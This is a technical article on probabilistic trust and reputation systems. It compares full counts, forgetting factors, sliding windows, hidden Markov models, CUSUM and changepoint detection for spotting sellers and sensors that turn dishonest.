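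This comparison covers a single month, and Gatta and colleagues stress that an agent that looks ahead will also count the income it gives up. In the example, the theft is worth ten months of fees, not counting the cost of restarting. An agent that expects to stay in business for years would do better to stay honest, unless it can quickly rebuild its reputation under a new name. In their model, a market can also require a deposit in proportion to the money an agent handles, so the penalty for theft grows with the amount the agent could steal. But the deposit ties up money, which makes honest work less profitable too.

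### Attacks in a simulated market

Whether these attacks are profitable depends on how buyers respond and who else is selling. Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested this in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, using a simulated market that ran for 1,000 days. They complained that designers usually test trust systems against sellers that cheat at random with a constant probability, which is the behaviour a Beta score assumes.

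Their market had 100 buyers and three groups of 250 sellers. The first group was honest, the second cheated at random on half its sales, and the third carried out a planned attack. Each buyer wanted up to five products a day, most of them cheap, and bought each one from the seller with the highest score. Buyers found out after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them, and then truthfully told all the other buyers. The scores were therefore based on better information than they would be in most real markets.

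The table gives a cheating seller's average profit in the second half of the simulation under Jøsang and Ismail's Beta Reputation System and under TRAVOS. Each figure is a percentage of an honest seller's profit.

| Strategy | Beta Reputation System | TRAVOS |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random on half of all sales | 62.9% | 57.6% |
| Be honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, open a new account | 59.2% | 73.8% |
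| Be honest on small sales, cheat on large ones | 126.2% | 225.1% |
| Always cheat, and keep opening new accounts | 229.0% | 310.0% |

Under both systems, random cheating was less profitable than honesty, but cheating on large sales was more profitable. Against the Beta system, a seller who cheated on large sales needed only about 80% as many sales as an honest seller. Kerr and Cohen chose the attackers' settings arbitrarily, so a tuned attack might have earned more. Cheating on large sales earned only 35.3% of honest profit under Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own system, in which a seller gains or loses trust in proportion to the value of each sale. This supports weighting reports by their stakes, at least where everyone can see the price.

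The second row is more favourable to the full count. Sellers that behaved well for 45 days and then cheated did worse than honest ones. The attack succeeded the first time, but by the next round buyers had apparently found reliable sellers with long records and preferred them to new accounts. A long memory therefore helped buyers by preserving what they knew about honest sellers. These attackers gave up their old accounts before the bad reports had built up, so the result doesn't show that a full count reacts quickly when an established seller turns bad.

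TRAVOS did worse than the simpler Beta system in all three planned attacks. Kerr and Cohen suggest two reasons. TRAVOS takes time to learn which reviewers are honest, which is wasted effort when all of them are. It also seems to react slowly when a familiar seller changes behaviour, because a buyer with enough experience of its own doesn't receive other buyers' warnings.

The last row of the table is more about identity than counting, since a seller that is always new can't be punished through its score. But it is relevant to what an attacker has to know. In another test, each attacker ran several strategies at once through separate accounts, without knowing which trust system was in use. Unsuccessful accounts made few sales. The attackers earned 288.3% of honest profit under the Beta system and 613.0% under TRAVOS.

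These percentages come from one run per combination, although Kerr and Cohen report very consistent results between runs. Two thirds of the sellers were dishonest, which is probably far more than in most working markets. Kerr and Cohen argue that successful cheating would attract more cheats, and that a defence shouldn't fail when there are many of them.

### How sellers behave on eBay

A seller that plans to leave a market no longer needs its reputation, so it can cheat buyers without worrying about its score. Kerr and Cohen call this the exit problem and consider it extremely difficult to combat. A full count makes it worse because the scores of sellers with the best records take longest to fall. If bad reports also arrive two weeks late, the seller may be gone before its score changes.

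Real markets provide some evidence of this. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) tracked eBay sellers and found that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. Some may have been exploiting their good reputations before they left. But the same pattern would appear if a seller lost interest, ran short of money, or left because bad ratings had ruined its sales. Sellers with lower reputations were in fact more likely to leave.

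The study also found that a seller's weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8% after its first negative rating. In a full count, one bad rating lowers the score of a seller with 98 good ones only from 0.99 to 0.98. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect on sales. Sellers may have tried less hard once their record was no longer perfect, or buyers may have become more willing to complain about a seller that others had already criticised. Under either explanation, the first bad report made others more likely, and a model that treats reports as independent with one fixed probability leaves this out.

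Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied a change on eBay that made seller ratings more accurate. Poorly rated sellers tended to get better ratings afterwards. Sellers did not leave at a higher rate, so the researchers attribute the improvement mainly to sellers behaving better rather than to bad sellers leaving. If they are right, a seller's reliability depends partly on what it can get away with, contrary to the fixed-trust assumption. But sellers who had been rated worse than others before the change were still rated worse after it, so past ratings remained a useful guide to which sellers were better, even though the sellers had changed.

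## The case for giving old reports less weight

An attacker who builds up a good record and then exploits it relies on the system continuing to count that record. The obvious defence is to give older reports less weight. If an agent may have changed since last month, last month's reports are weaker evidence than this morning's about what the next report will be. The Beta method can do this with a *forgetting factor* r, a number between 0 and 1. Each time a report arrives, the system multiplies all its existing evidence by r and then adds the new report.

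Let S and F be the weighted numbers of consistent and inconsistent reports, both zero at the start, and let x be 1 for a consistent report and 0 for an inconsistent one. Each report changes them as follows:

S ← r·S + x

F ← r·F + (1−x)

score = (S+1) / (S+F+2)

After k further reports, a report has a weight of r^k. With r = 0.9, the weight is 0.35 after ten further reports and 0.005 after fifty. Setting r to 1 counts all reports equally, and setting it to 0 leaves only the latest report. The system still stores just two numbers per agent.

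Jøsang and Ismail included this factor in their 2002 system because agents may change their behaviour, and suggested adjusting it to how quickly the agent is expected to change. They took it from Jøsang's 1998 doctoral thesis. The core Beta model therefore assumes fixed trust, but not every system built on it does, and objections to that assumption apply only when r = 1.

ElSalamouny and colleagues illustrate the effect with five good reports followed by a bad one. Under a full count, the score is 6/7, or 0.86, after the good reports and 0.75 after the bad one. With r = 0.5, the five good reports add up to only 31/16, so the score is 0.75. The bad report then lowers it to 0.496, a forecast that another bad report is slightly more likely than not. That forecast is still too optimistic for an agent that has just broken down, and too pessimistic for one that makes an occasional mistake.

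A *sliding window* discounts old reports more crudely, keeping the latest w at full weight and dropping the rest. With w = 10 and a perfect record, the score is 11/12, and two bad reports in a row lower it to 9/12. The system has to store the individual reports so that it can drop the oldest when a new one arrives. An attacker who knows w can also work out exactly when a defection will drop out of the record.

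Jøsang and Ismail plotted what happens when an agent gives 25 good reports and then 25 bad ones. On the scale from 0 to 1, their formulas give these scores:

| Forgetting factor | After 25 good reports | After 5 bad reports | After 25 bad reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full count) | 0.963 | 0.813 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.911 | 0.560 | 0.139 |
| 0.7 | 0.812 | 0.293 | 0.188 |

A lower factor makes the score settle sooner, but at a less extreme value. With r = 0.7, no agent can score more than 0.8125. Below r = 2/3, no agent can reach a cut-off of 0.8.

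### A limit on the evidence

The scores stop short of 0 and 1 because the total weight of the reports levels off. After n reports, that weight, S+F, is 1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1) = (1−r^n)/(1−r), which approaches 1/(1−r), or 10 when r = 0.9. The flat prior adds 2, so α+β never exceeds 12. By Wang and Singh's measure, certainty therefore never gets above 0.72, the value for ten unanimous reports, even if the agent has been perfect for a year.

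ElSalamouny and colleagues prove this limit, but in their commentary they put it at ten and compare the resulting certainty with that of a full count after eight reports. Their formula gives a limit of twelve, which matches a full count after ten reports. The lower figures fit a slightly different method, in which the prior fades along with the reports.

*A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2004) uses that other method. It starts from Beta(1,1) and multiplies α and β themselves by the factor, so α+β approaches 1/(1−r). After a long record, the prior no longer has any effect, and the score is a weighted average of past reports. A long perfect record therefore brings the score arbitrarily close to 1 and the variance close to zero.

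The two methods also treat inactivity differently. Buchegger and Le Boudec shrink both parameters when an agent has been inactive, so that a device the network has shut out can redeem itself. But multiplying α and β by the same number doesn't change α/(α+β), so inactivity alone can't lift a device over the cut-off in their system, though it does make the next report count for more.

If the reports fade and the prior stays, every score moves towards 0.5 when no new reports arrive. This is called *decay towards the prior*. With a flat prior, multiplying S and F by r is the same as raising the Beta density to the power r and rescaling it, which flattens the density. The system becomes less sure of the agent because the agent may have changed while nobody was checking. If the system applies r = 0.9 once per idle period, a sensor with a perfect record drops below 0.8 after 12 idle periods, and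 an operator would have to check it again before relying on it.

*An Adaptive Probabilistic Trust Model and its Evaluation* (Hang, Wang and Singh, 2008) describes a small simulation of agents that recommend other agents, honestly for the first 10 rounds and maliciously for the last 10. When the system kept all past evidence, the estimated probability of a good recommendation ended at about 0.5. When it discounted past evidence by 40% each round, the estimate fell faster and much further, and at 80% it fell faster still. But at 80% the certainty stayed low throughout, because hardly any evidence survived from one round to the next.

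### Bursts and con-men

Take the roadside sensor of the running example with r = 0.9 and a long, perfect record. Its total weight has settled at 10, so its score depends only on F:

score = (11−F) / 12

The agent passes the cut-off of 0.8 as long as F is at most 1.4. If an attacker now takes over and falsifies every report, the score drops from 0.917 to 0.833 after the first bad report and to 0.758 after the second. When all reports counted equally, one perfect day gave the attacker six hours before the score fell below the cut-off. With forgetting, the attacker gets only two reports, or ten seconds, and a longer good record would not extend that.

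The con-man does much better. Suppose its score is 0.8, so that F = 1.4. One defection raises F to 0.9 · 1.4 + 1 = 2.26, and g good reports then shrink it to 2.26 · 0.9^g. F returns to 1.4 at g ≈ 4.5, so the con-man needs 5 good reports per defection instead of the 4 it needs under a full count. It can therefore defect in one report in six indefinitely, instead of one in five.

Even that small gain comes from the fixed prior, which pulls every score towards 0.5, not from forgetting. In Buchegger and Le Boudec's method, where the prior fades, the con-man needs only three or four good reports per defection at r = 0.9. A window of ten reports allows two defections in every eleven. When a trusted agent turns bad, forgetting shortens the burst of harm from hours to seconds, but it barely reduces the steady rate at which a patient attacker can do damage.

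Giving old reports less weight also lets an agent regain trust with fewer good reports. Suppose an agent with 98 good reports behaves badly 100 times in a row. With a full count, it would need 305 more good reports to return to a score of 0.8. With r = 0.9, F can never exceed 10, and 19 good reports bring F below 1.4 however long the bad behavior lasted. For the sensor, that takes just over a minute and a half.

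*A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) reports the same pattern for connected household and industrial devices. In its simulation, a device attacks during two stretches of 50 time slots and behaves well in between. An equally weighted average lags behind the attacks. An exponentially weighted average, which is what a forgetting factor produces once the prior has faded, detects each attack quickly but lets the device recover its reputation almost as soon as the attack stops. The paper argues that trust shouldn't recover at all after a short burst of attacks. That is a judgement about intent as much as statistics, since the same fast recovery would be appropriate for a sensor that had a wet lens for ten minutes.

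One way to slow the recovery is to remember bad reports for longer than good ones. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021), which deals with networks that control physical equipment, applies a lower forgetting factor to good behaviour than to bad. Suppose the factors are 0.9 for good reports and 0.98 for bad ones. The con-man then needs 23 good reports per defection. But an honest sensor that is right 90% of the time ends up with an average score of about 0.63, because its mistakes fade more slowly than its successes. An operator could lower the cut-off to let that sensor pass, but this would undo much of the gain against the con-man.

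### The price in false alarms

Ordinary forgetting with a single factor has a milder form of this problem. Suppose an honest sensor's reports are independent and consistent 90% of the time. With r = 0.9, its F averages 1, so its score averages 10/12, or 0.833. The average is below 0.9 because the prior still has a sixth of the total weight and moves the average towards 0.5. The variance of F is 0.9 · 0.1/(1−r²), so the score's standard deviation is 0.057. The score is therefore below 0.8 about 26% of the time, even though nothing is wrong with the sensor. Under a full count of 100 reports, the chance of a score below 0.8 is 0.2%.

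Two errors can be enough to trigger this. Starting from a clean record, one error leaves the score at 0.833, and a second within the next eight reports takes it below the cut-off. A sensor that errs one time in ten has a 57% chance of making a second error within those eight reports.

Ziauddin, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things*, make this their main complaint about systems that favour recent behaviour. A well-known, honest provider can look malicious after a few bad transactions caused by a technical fault, while a malicious one can look trustworthy after a few good ones. They are right about the direction of both errors. How often they happen depends heavily on r:

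| Forgetting factor | Highest possible score | Bad reports needed to fall below 0.8 | Good reports per con-man defection | Average score of an honest 90% sensor | Time that sensor spends below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.917 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.833 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 0.955 | 4 | 4.3 | 0.864 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 0.981 | 11 | 4.1 | 0.885 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 22 | 4.1 | 0.892 | under 0.1% |
| Full count of 100 reports | 0.990 | 25 | 4 | 0.892 | 0.2% |

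The table assumes a long record in every row but the last, and a perfect one for the third column. Mild forgetting looks much better in the table than in the r = 0.9 example. With r = 0.98, the honest sensor is almost never flagged, and an attacker who takes over after a perfect year gets only 11 bad reports, which is under a minute at the intersection. The difference between 2 reports and 11 is small compared with the three months that a full count would allow. It would matter if a single bad report could kill somebody, but in that case 2 would also be too many.

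Operators can also keep r = 0.9 and lower the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.7, the honest sensor would spend only about 2.5% of its time below it, and an attacker with a perfect record would fall below it at the third bad report. But a con-man would then need fewer than three good reports per defection, so it could be wrong nearly 30% of the time. It seems better to choose the cut-off first, because it sets the steady rate of harm, while r mostly sets the size of the burst.

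These figures hold only if errors are independent. If errors come in runs, as with the misread mailbox, a short memory lowers the trust score sharply. At r = 0.9, two errors spread over a hundred reports would not get the sensor flagged, but two in a row would.

### When forgetting predicts better

False alarms and bursts matter for a system that has to accept or reject agents. ElSalamouny and colleagues offer a different test, for systems meant to forecast the next report as accurately as possible. They describe the agent with a hidden Markov model, in which the agent moves at random between unseen states, each with its own probability of a consistent report. They then ask how far, on average, the Beta score with forgetting is from σ, the true probability that the agent's next report will be consistent.

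Their measure is the mean squared error, which splits into three terms:

error = E[score²] − 2·E[score·σ] + E[σ²]

The last term depends only on the agent and measures how large and how variable its true probability is. The first term measures the same properties of the score, so it grows when the score fluctuates more. The middle term is large when the score is high at the times when σ is high, and because this term is subtracted, good tracking reduces the error. Lowering r tends to improve the tracking but also to make the score noisier.

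Most of the paper is algebra that expresses these terms through r, the agent's probabilities of moving between states, its long-run share of time in each state, and its success probability in each. The key step is an infinite sum, I + rA′ + r²A′² + …, where A′ holds the probabilities of the previous state given the present one. The k-th power of A′ gives the probabilities of the state k reports ago given the present one, and r^k is the weight the score still gives a report of that age. The sum equals (I−rA′)^(−1), so the final formula needs one matrix inverse and no simulation. The formula holds for an agent that can get from every state to every other, doesn't run through them in a fixed cycle, and has a very long record.

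They apply the formula to an agent with four states, whose success probabilities are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. After each report, the agent stays in its state with probability s, which they call its stability, and otherwise moves to one of the other three with equal probability. Putting numbers into the formula gives these errors:

| Stability s | Average stay, in reports | Best r | Error at the best r | Error at r = 0.9 | Error of the full count |
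|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1 (full count) | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.109 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.141 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.145 |
| 1 | for ever | 1 (full count) | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |

The full count predicts best at both ends. In the top row the agent changes state more often than not, so its latest reports are little help in predicting its next state, and the long-run average is the best guess. At s = 0.25 the next state doesn't depend on the present one, so the reports are exchangeable even though the agent changes constantly, and the error of the full count falls to zero. Frequent change alone therefore doesn't justify forgetting. Forgetting helps only when change is rare enough for the recent past to resemble the near future.

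ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that the unmodified Beta model predicts better than any forgetting when agents are very stable, but their proof covers only a stability of exactly 1. The agent in the fourth row of the table changes state once in a thousand reports, which is very stable by most standards, yet the full count's error is about twenty times that of the best forgetting factor. This is because the formula assumes an endless record, over which even this agent changes state infinitely often, so the full count ends up estimating the average of all four states.

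The paper acknowledges that the error has no single limit as s and r both approach 1, because its value depends on which gets there faster. In practice, it is more useful to compare the average time between the agent's changes with the length of the record. Over 100 reports, the agent with s = 0.999 has a 90% chance of not changing, and counting them all equally would work well. Over 100,000 reports, an equal count would be nearly worthless as a forecast.

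So the result supports counting every report fully when the record is short or the agent doesn't change, and giving old reports less weight when the record is long and the agent changes now and then. It doesn't directly cover an attacker, who chooses when to change instead of changing at random. It also compares only different values of r. A system that knew the agent's states and how it moves between them could forecast better than any of these scores by filtering the reports through the hidden Markov model itself.

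### Choosing the factor

Buchegger and Le Boudec offer a rule of thumb:

r = 1 − 1/m

Here m is the order of magnitude of the number of reports over which it makes sense to treat the agent as unchanging. They justify this r by noting that the total evidence then levels off at m, so an endless record with forgetting carries the same weight as m reports counted in full. Their simulations of a 50-device network varied the use of second-hand reports rather than r, and they don't explain how to estimate m, as ElSalamouny and colleagues point out.

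With s = 0.99, the four-state agent stays in a state for 100 reports on average, so the rule gives m = 100 and r = 0.99. The resulting error is 0.080, almost four times the error with the best factor, 0.87, which corresponds to an m of about 8. When the average stay grows tenfold to 1,000 reports, the best m grows only to about 20.

A memory as long as the average stay is too long here because it usually includes reports from before a change, and because the states in this example differ so much that a handful of reports is enough to tell most of them apart. If an agent moved only between 0.9 and 0.8, a long memory would do less harm and a short one would mostly add noise. The rule is safer if m is the number of reports over which a change is *unlikely*, which is much smaller than the average number between changes.

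Trial and error is the usual alternative. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, tried discount rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on simulated referrers, agents that pass on information about others. Heavier discounting gave better predictions for four kinds of behaviour, including a sudden decline and a slow random drift. For referrers that switched regularly or behaved completely at random, no rate was clearly best, and the answer seemed to depend on incidental details such as the random numbers used. Each step of the simulation contained 50 transactions, so a system that kept only the latest step still had plenty of evidence. The advantage of heavy discounting may therefore not carry over to a sensor that the system checks one report at a time.

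Their own proposal removes the hand-set factor. The system treats an agent's past record as if it were a witness, and scores this witness by how well it predicts the agent's latest batch of behaviour. They call the result *trust in history*, and the system uses it as the weight of the old evidence when it adds the new. The witness's error on each batch is

e = √[(m−a)² + v]

where m and v are the mean and variance of the Beta distribution from the past record, and a is the share of good reports in the new batch. Suppose the past record has 45 good reports out of 50. If the new batch is also 90% good, the error is 0.05 and the accuracy 0.95. If only 10% of the new batch is good, the accuracy is 0.21. The system adds the accuracy to the witness's good count and the error to its bad count, after scaling both down when either batch is too small or too mixed to be informative. (The printed algorithm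 has these two the wrong way round, which would give the past more weight the worse it predicted.)

The algorithm has the advantage of keeping a long memory for stable agents and a short one for erratic agents, without anyone having to know in advance which are which. Its weakness is that it never discounts old evidence about how reliable an agent's history is. After 100 batches with an accuracy of 0.95, one batch with an accuracy of 0.2 lowers the weight of the past by less than 0.01. If an agent turns bad after behaving steadily for a long time, its old reports therefore still carry a high weight. The algorithm no longer assumes that trust in the agent is fixed, but it makes the same assumption about trust in the agent's history.

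More recent systems adapt more abruptly. Ziauddin and colleagues survey several, mostly for connected devices and vehicles. One, by Khan and colleagues, uses a longer window while an agent behaves well and a shorter one when it behaves badly. The shorter window lets the score fall quickly once the agent starts behaving badly, but it also lets a few good reports restore the score. Another, by Zhang and colleagues, sets the forgetting factor from the gap between an agent's present score and its old one. This avoids the slow reaction that comes from relying on history, but it risks mistaking a run of bad luck for a change in the agent.

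A window of fixed duration, such as the last hour, may hold hundreds of reports at a busy junction and two on a quiet road at night. With two reports and a flat prior, the score can't exceed 0.75, so every honest sensor on the quiet road would fall below a cut-off of 0.8. Ziauddin and colleagues instead lengthen the window until it contains enough transactions. They also take the harmonic mean of the average trust score and a measure of how recent the scores are, which is meant to stop a few recent results from changing the total too much.

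In their experiments, the system was about 44% more accurate than earlier ones at detecting on-off attackers, and it continued to perform well as the share of such attackers grew. But the systems also differ in how they filter other agents' recommendations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the window. A window that stretches in quiet periods also has a drawback. On the empty road at night, it may reach back to the previous afternoon, and a sensor that an attacker took over at dusk would still benefit from its daytime record.

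## The case for modelling the change itself

A forgetting factor makes a score react to change without describing how agents change. The same factor must handle both a lens that slowly gathers dust and a sensor that an attacker takes over between two reports. The alternative is to model the change itself. If honest sensors can become compromised, the model can describe how each kind behaves and how often one turns into the other. The system can then use the reports to estimate how likely it is that a given sensor has switched. ElSalamouny and colleagues recommend building a model that includes changing behaviour and deriving the scoring rule from it, rather than starting from fixed trust and adding a correction.

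### Two steps for each report

A hidden Markov model for this problem needs only two states. Suppose an honest sensor's reports are consistent 95% of the time and a compromised sensor's 20% of the time. Before each report, an honest sensor has a 1% chance of becoming compromised, and a compromised one never recovers. Let p be the probability, given the reports so far, that the sensor is compromised. The system first allows for the chance that the sensor has just switched:

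q = p + 0.01 · (1−p)

It then applies Bayes' theorem to the new report. If the report is inconsistent, the new probability is

p = 0.8·q / [0.8·q + 0.05·(1−q)]

If the report is consistent, 0.2 replaces 0.8 and 0.95 replaces 0.05.

During a long run of consistent reports, p settles at about 0.003, because each report lowers it and each prediction step raises it again. If an inconsistent report then arrives, the prediction step first gives q = 0.013. An inconsistent report is 16 times as likely from a compromised sensor as from an honest one, so p jumps to 0.17. The trust score is the predicted probability that the next report will be consistent, 0.95·(1−q) + 0.2·q, with q from the next prediction step.

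| Reports | Probability of compromise | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| long run of consistent reports | 0.003 | 0.94 |
| first inconsistent report | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| second in a row | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| third in a row | 0.98 | 0.21 |

Because p can't settle below 0.003, a sensor's perfect record over a year gives an attacker almost no more protection than a perfect record over a minute. Under a full count, the longer record would protect the attacker more.

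An isolated error also has little lasting effect on the filter's estimate. If consistent reports follow the first bad one, p falls from 0.17 to 0.04, then to 0.01. Two errors in a row therefore raise p much higher than two errors fifty reports apart, although the system stores only one number per agent.

The 1% switching rate is a guess, but the result doesn't depend on it strongly. With a rate of 1 in 10,000, three bad reports in a row raise p to 0.35 and a fourth raises it to 0.90, so a hundredfold error in the rate delays detection by only one or two reports. The rate also determines how the score changes while an agent is silent, because only the prediction step applies then. The score of a sensor with a perfect record falls below 0.8 after about 22 report intervals without a report.

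### Trust systems that learn the states

*Comparison of the Beta and the Hidden Markov Models of Trust in Dynamic Environments* (Moe, Helvik and Knapskog, 2009) tested a filter of this kind with a trusted and an untrusted state. Agents could switch between the states in either direction and stayed in each for 100 time units on average. The chance of a switch depended on the time since the last observation, so the filter could handle reports that arrived at irregular intervals. After 20 good reports, the probability of the trusted state fell below 0.5 at the third bad report, while a Beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 took six bad reports to fall below 0.5.

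This comparison depends heavily on the forgetting factor. With a factor of 0.7, the Beta score would have fallen below 0.5 after two bad reports. Moe and colleagues also found settings that made their model behave much like a Beta score with that factor, so speed alone is weak evidence for hidden states. They acknowledge that the extra parameters are hard to estimate, and they set them by hand in this comparison.

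ElSalamouny (2011), in *Probabilistic trust models in network security*, estimates a hidden Markov model's probabilities from the record with the Baum–Welch algorithm. The algorithm starts from a guessed model and uses it to calculate how likely the agent was to be in each state at each past report. It then re-estimates the model's probabilities from counts weighted by these likelihoods, and repeats both steps. It aims to find the model under which the observed record is most probable. ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen (2010), in *HMM-based Trust Model*, note that the algorithm may stop at a local maximum, so a different starting guess could give a different model.

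The thesis proves that choosing the most probable model also minimises the long-run forecasting error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, if the record is long enough. But the proof requires an agent that can always get from any state to any other, which rules out a sensor that never recovers from a takeover. Also, a sensor that has never been compromised has produced no data on how it would behave if it were, so an operator would have to learn this from other sensors or guess.

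Another theorem in the thesis concerns observers who see only some of an agent's interactions. If an observer takes part in each interaction with probability c, and A holds the agent's switching probabilities, then the switching probabilities between the interactions this observer sees are

A′ = c·A · (I − (1−c)·A)^(−1)

where I is the identity matrix. For the sensor with a 1% chance of compromise per interaction, an observer who sees one interaction in five should allow for a 4.8% chance between sightings. Two observers who use the same rate for the same agent may therefore both be wrong.

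ElSalamouny compared the learned model with Beta scores on the four-state agent from the error analysis of forgetting, using records of 200 reports each. The learned model had only two states, so it couldn't match the agent exactly. When the agent changed state often, the learned model forecast better than the Beta score at any forgetting factor. When the agent was more stable, the learned model still forecast better at most forgetting factors, but the Beta score was slightly better over a certain range. An operator who sees only reports has no formal way to find that range, which is a fair argument for the learned model.

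But the learned model needs a lot of data. In another simulation, which pooled reports from two observers, the Beta score had the smaller error when there were few interactions, and the hidden Markov model did better only as the records grew. ElSalamouny therefore advises using Beta scores for short records and hidden Markov models for long ones. In a network whose members often leave and return under new names, the records may never become long enough for a hidden Markov model.

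*A Probabilistic Model for Trust and Reputation* (Vogiatzis, MacGillivray and Chli, 2010) treats θ, the probability of a good outcome, as a hidden state that can change over time. This avoids having to choose a few separate types of behaviour.

### Adding up the evidence for a change

If the system only needs to know when to stop relying on an agent, it can use a simpler calculation. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. For each report, it adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

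S ← max(0, S + ln[P(report | compromised) / P(report | honest)])

The system raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. With the probabilities used above, an inconsistent report adds ln(0.8/0.05) = 2.77 and a consistent one subtracts ln(0.95/0.2) = 1.56. Here is a run with h = 8:

| Report | S |
|---|---|
| consistent | 0 |
| inconsistent | 2.77 |
| consistent | 1.21 |
| consistent | 0 |
| inconsistent | 2.77 |
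| inconsistent | 5.55 |
| consistent | 3.99 |
| inconsistent | 6.76 |
| inconsistent | 9.53, alarm |

The reset at zero prevents an agent from saving up credit. Without it, 1,000 consistent reports would take the total to −1,558, and an attacker could send more than 500 bad reports before the total rose above zero again. The last time S was zero is also an estimate of when the change happened, so the operator knows which reports to re-examine.

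A lower limit catches changes sooner but raises more false alarms. To compare CUSUM with the scores from earlier sections, suppose a sensor is consistent 95% of the time while honest and 20% of the time after an attacker takes over. The scores flag the sensor when they fall below 0.8. The full count includes 1,000 reports from before the takeover. The calculation for the other methods assumes no recent errors, which makes detection slowest. All figures are average numbers of reports, and those for forgetting are approximate.

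| Method | Reports from takeover to detection | Reports before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Full count | 250 | practically never, once the record is long |
| Forgetting, r = 0.98 | 14 | over 1,000,000 |
| Forgetting, r = 0.95 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Forgetting, r = 0.9 | 2.5 | 75 |
| CUSUM, h = 8 | 4.4 | 7,900 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 2.8 | 400 |

At one report every five seconds, the full count takes about 21 minutes to flag the sensor. CUSUM with a limit of 8 takes 22 seconds and flags an honest sensor about once every 11 hours. It is slightly faster than forgetting with r = 0.95 and raises about an eighth as many false alarms. Both methods raise many false alarms when set to react within two or three reports, but forgetting raises far more.

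Some of this advantage comes from information that a forgetting factor doesn't use. The steps of 2.77 and −1.56 are the right ones for an agent whose success rate falls from 95% to 20%, which is exactly how the agent in the comparison changes. The false-alarm figures again assume that errors are independent, and three errors in a row would set off CUSUM with either limit.

### Restarting the counts

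An operator often doesn't know an agent's reliability before or after a change. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) estimates both from the data. It defines the *run length* as the number of observations since the last change. For agents, a trust system would keep a probability for each possible run length, along with a Beta distribution based only on the reports in that run.

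Before each report, every run either continues or ends. The chance that it ends, the *hazard rate*, is constant if changes are equally likely at all times. If the run ends, the counts restart at the prior. The system then multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability of the new report under that run's Beta distribution, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The trust score is the average of the Beta scores, weighted by these probabilities. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) points out that this is essentially the calculation for a hidden Markov model whose hidden state is the run length.

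Take a sensor with 98 consistent reports, so its distribution is Beta(99,1). Suppose for simplicity that the system is certain no change has happened yet, and that the hazard rate is 1%. Then an inconsistent report arrives. Under the old counts, it had a probability of 1/100, and under restarted counts 1/2. The probability of a change is therefore

0.01 · 0.5 / (0.01 · 0.5 + 0.99 · 0.01) = 0.34

A second inconsistent report raises the probability of a change to 0.95. The trust score falls from 0.985 to 0.76 after the first such report and to 0.29 after the second. If the sensor had made 5 errors in its first 100 reports, the next error would raise the probability of a change to only 0.08. The method thus learns how surprising an error is for each agent, whereas the two-state filter assumes this in advance.

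The list of run lengths grows by one with every report. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the longest ones once their total probability is negligible, for example below 1 in 10,000. They tested the method on measurements from a drilled well, stock returns and dates of coal-mining disasters, none of which involves an opponent. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) comes closer to a market, since it uses the method to choose repeatedly among options whose rewards switch.

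In the sensor example, about four consistent reports after the two bad ones would make "no change" the more likely explanation again. That is reasonable for an honest sensor that had two unlucky readings, but it would also help a con-man regain trust after cheating.

### A trial with ten changing agents

Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees*, compared these approaches in a simulated choice among ten agents. Their own method uses a full count to pick the agent with the highest score and a *Page–Hinkley test*, a relative of CUSUM, to drop agents that get worse. The test doesn't need to know an agent's reliability in advance. It compares each outcome o (1 for success, 0 for failure) with the agent's average so far, ō, and keeps the total

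d = Σ (o − ō + 0.05)

The system drops the agent if d falls more than 12 below its highest value so far. The 0.05 allows for small declines. This is a cautious setting, since if an agent were 90% reliable for 100 interactions and then became 20% reliable, the system would drop it after about 20 more interactions.

The researchers simulated five kinds of change. Each changing agent had a good reliability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 and a bad one of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Each run began with 100 interactions with randomly chosen agents, to provide initial records, and continued until the system had 500 successes. The table shows the percentage of interactions that failed when six of the ten agents could change, averaged over 100 runs.

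| Behaviour of changing agents | Full count | Forgetting, r = 0.8 | Hidden Markov model | Full count with change test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 27.1 | 23.9 | 25.4 | 23.4 |
| Same, but the best agents turn bad | 58.7 | 54.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 |
| Good, bad, then good again | 19.7 | 18.9 | 21.9 | 20.2 |
| Alternating at regular intervals | 24.5 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 24.1 |
| Good or bad at random each time | 23.9 | 26.7 | 26.0 | 23.9 |

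In the 20 combinations of behaviour and share of changing agents, the change test did significantly better than the full count in 9 and never significantly worse. It won 13 and lost 1 against forgetting, and won 10 and lost none against the hidden Markov model. It also beat a more complicated change detector, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, in 18. Its one loss, to forgetting, came when eight agents turned bad and then good again, because the system didn't take back agents it had dropped.

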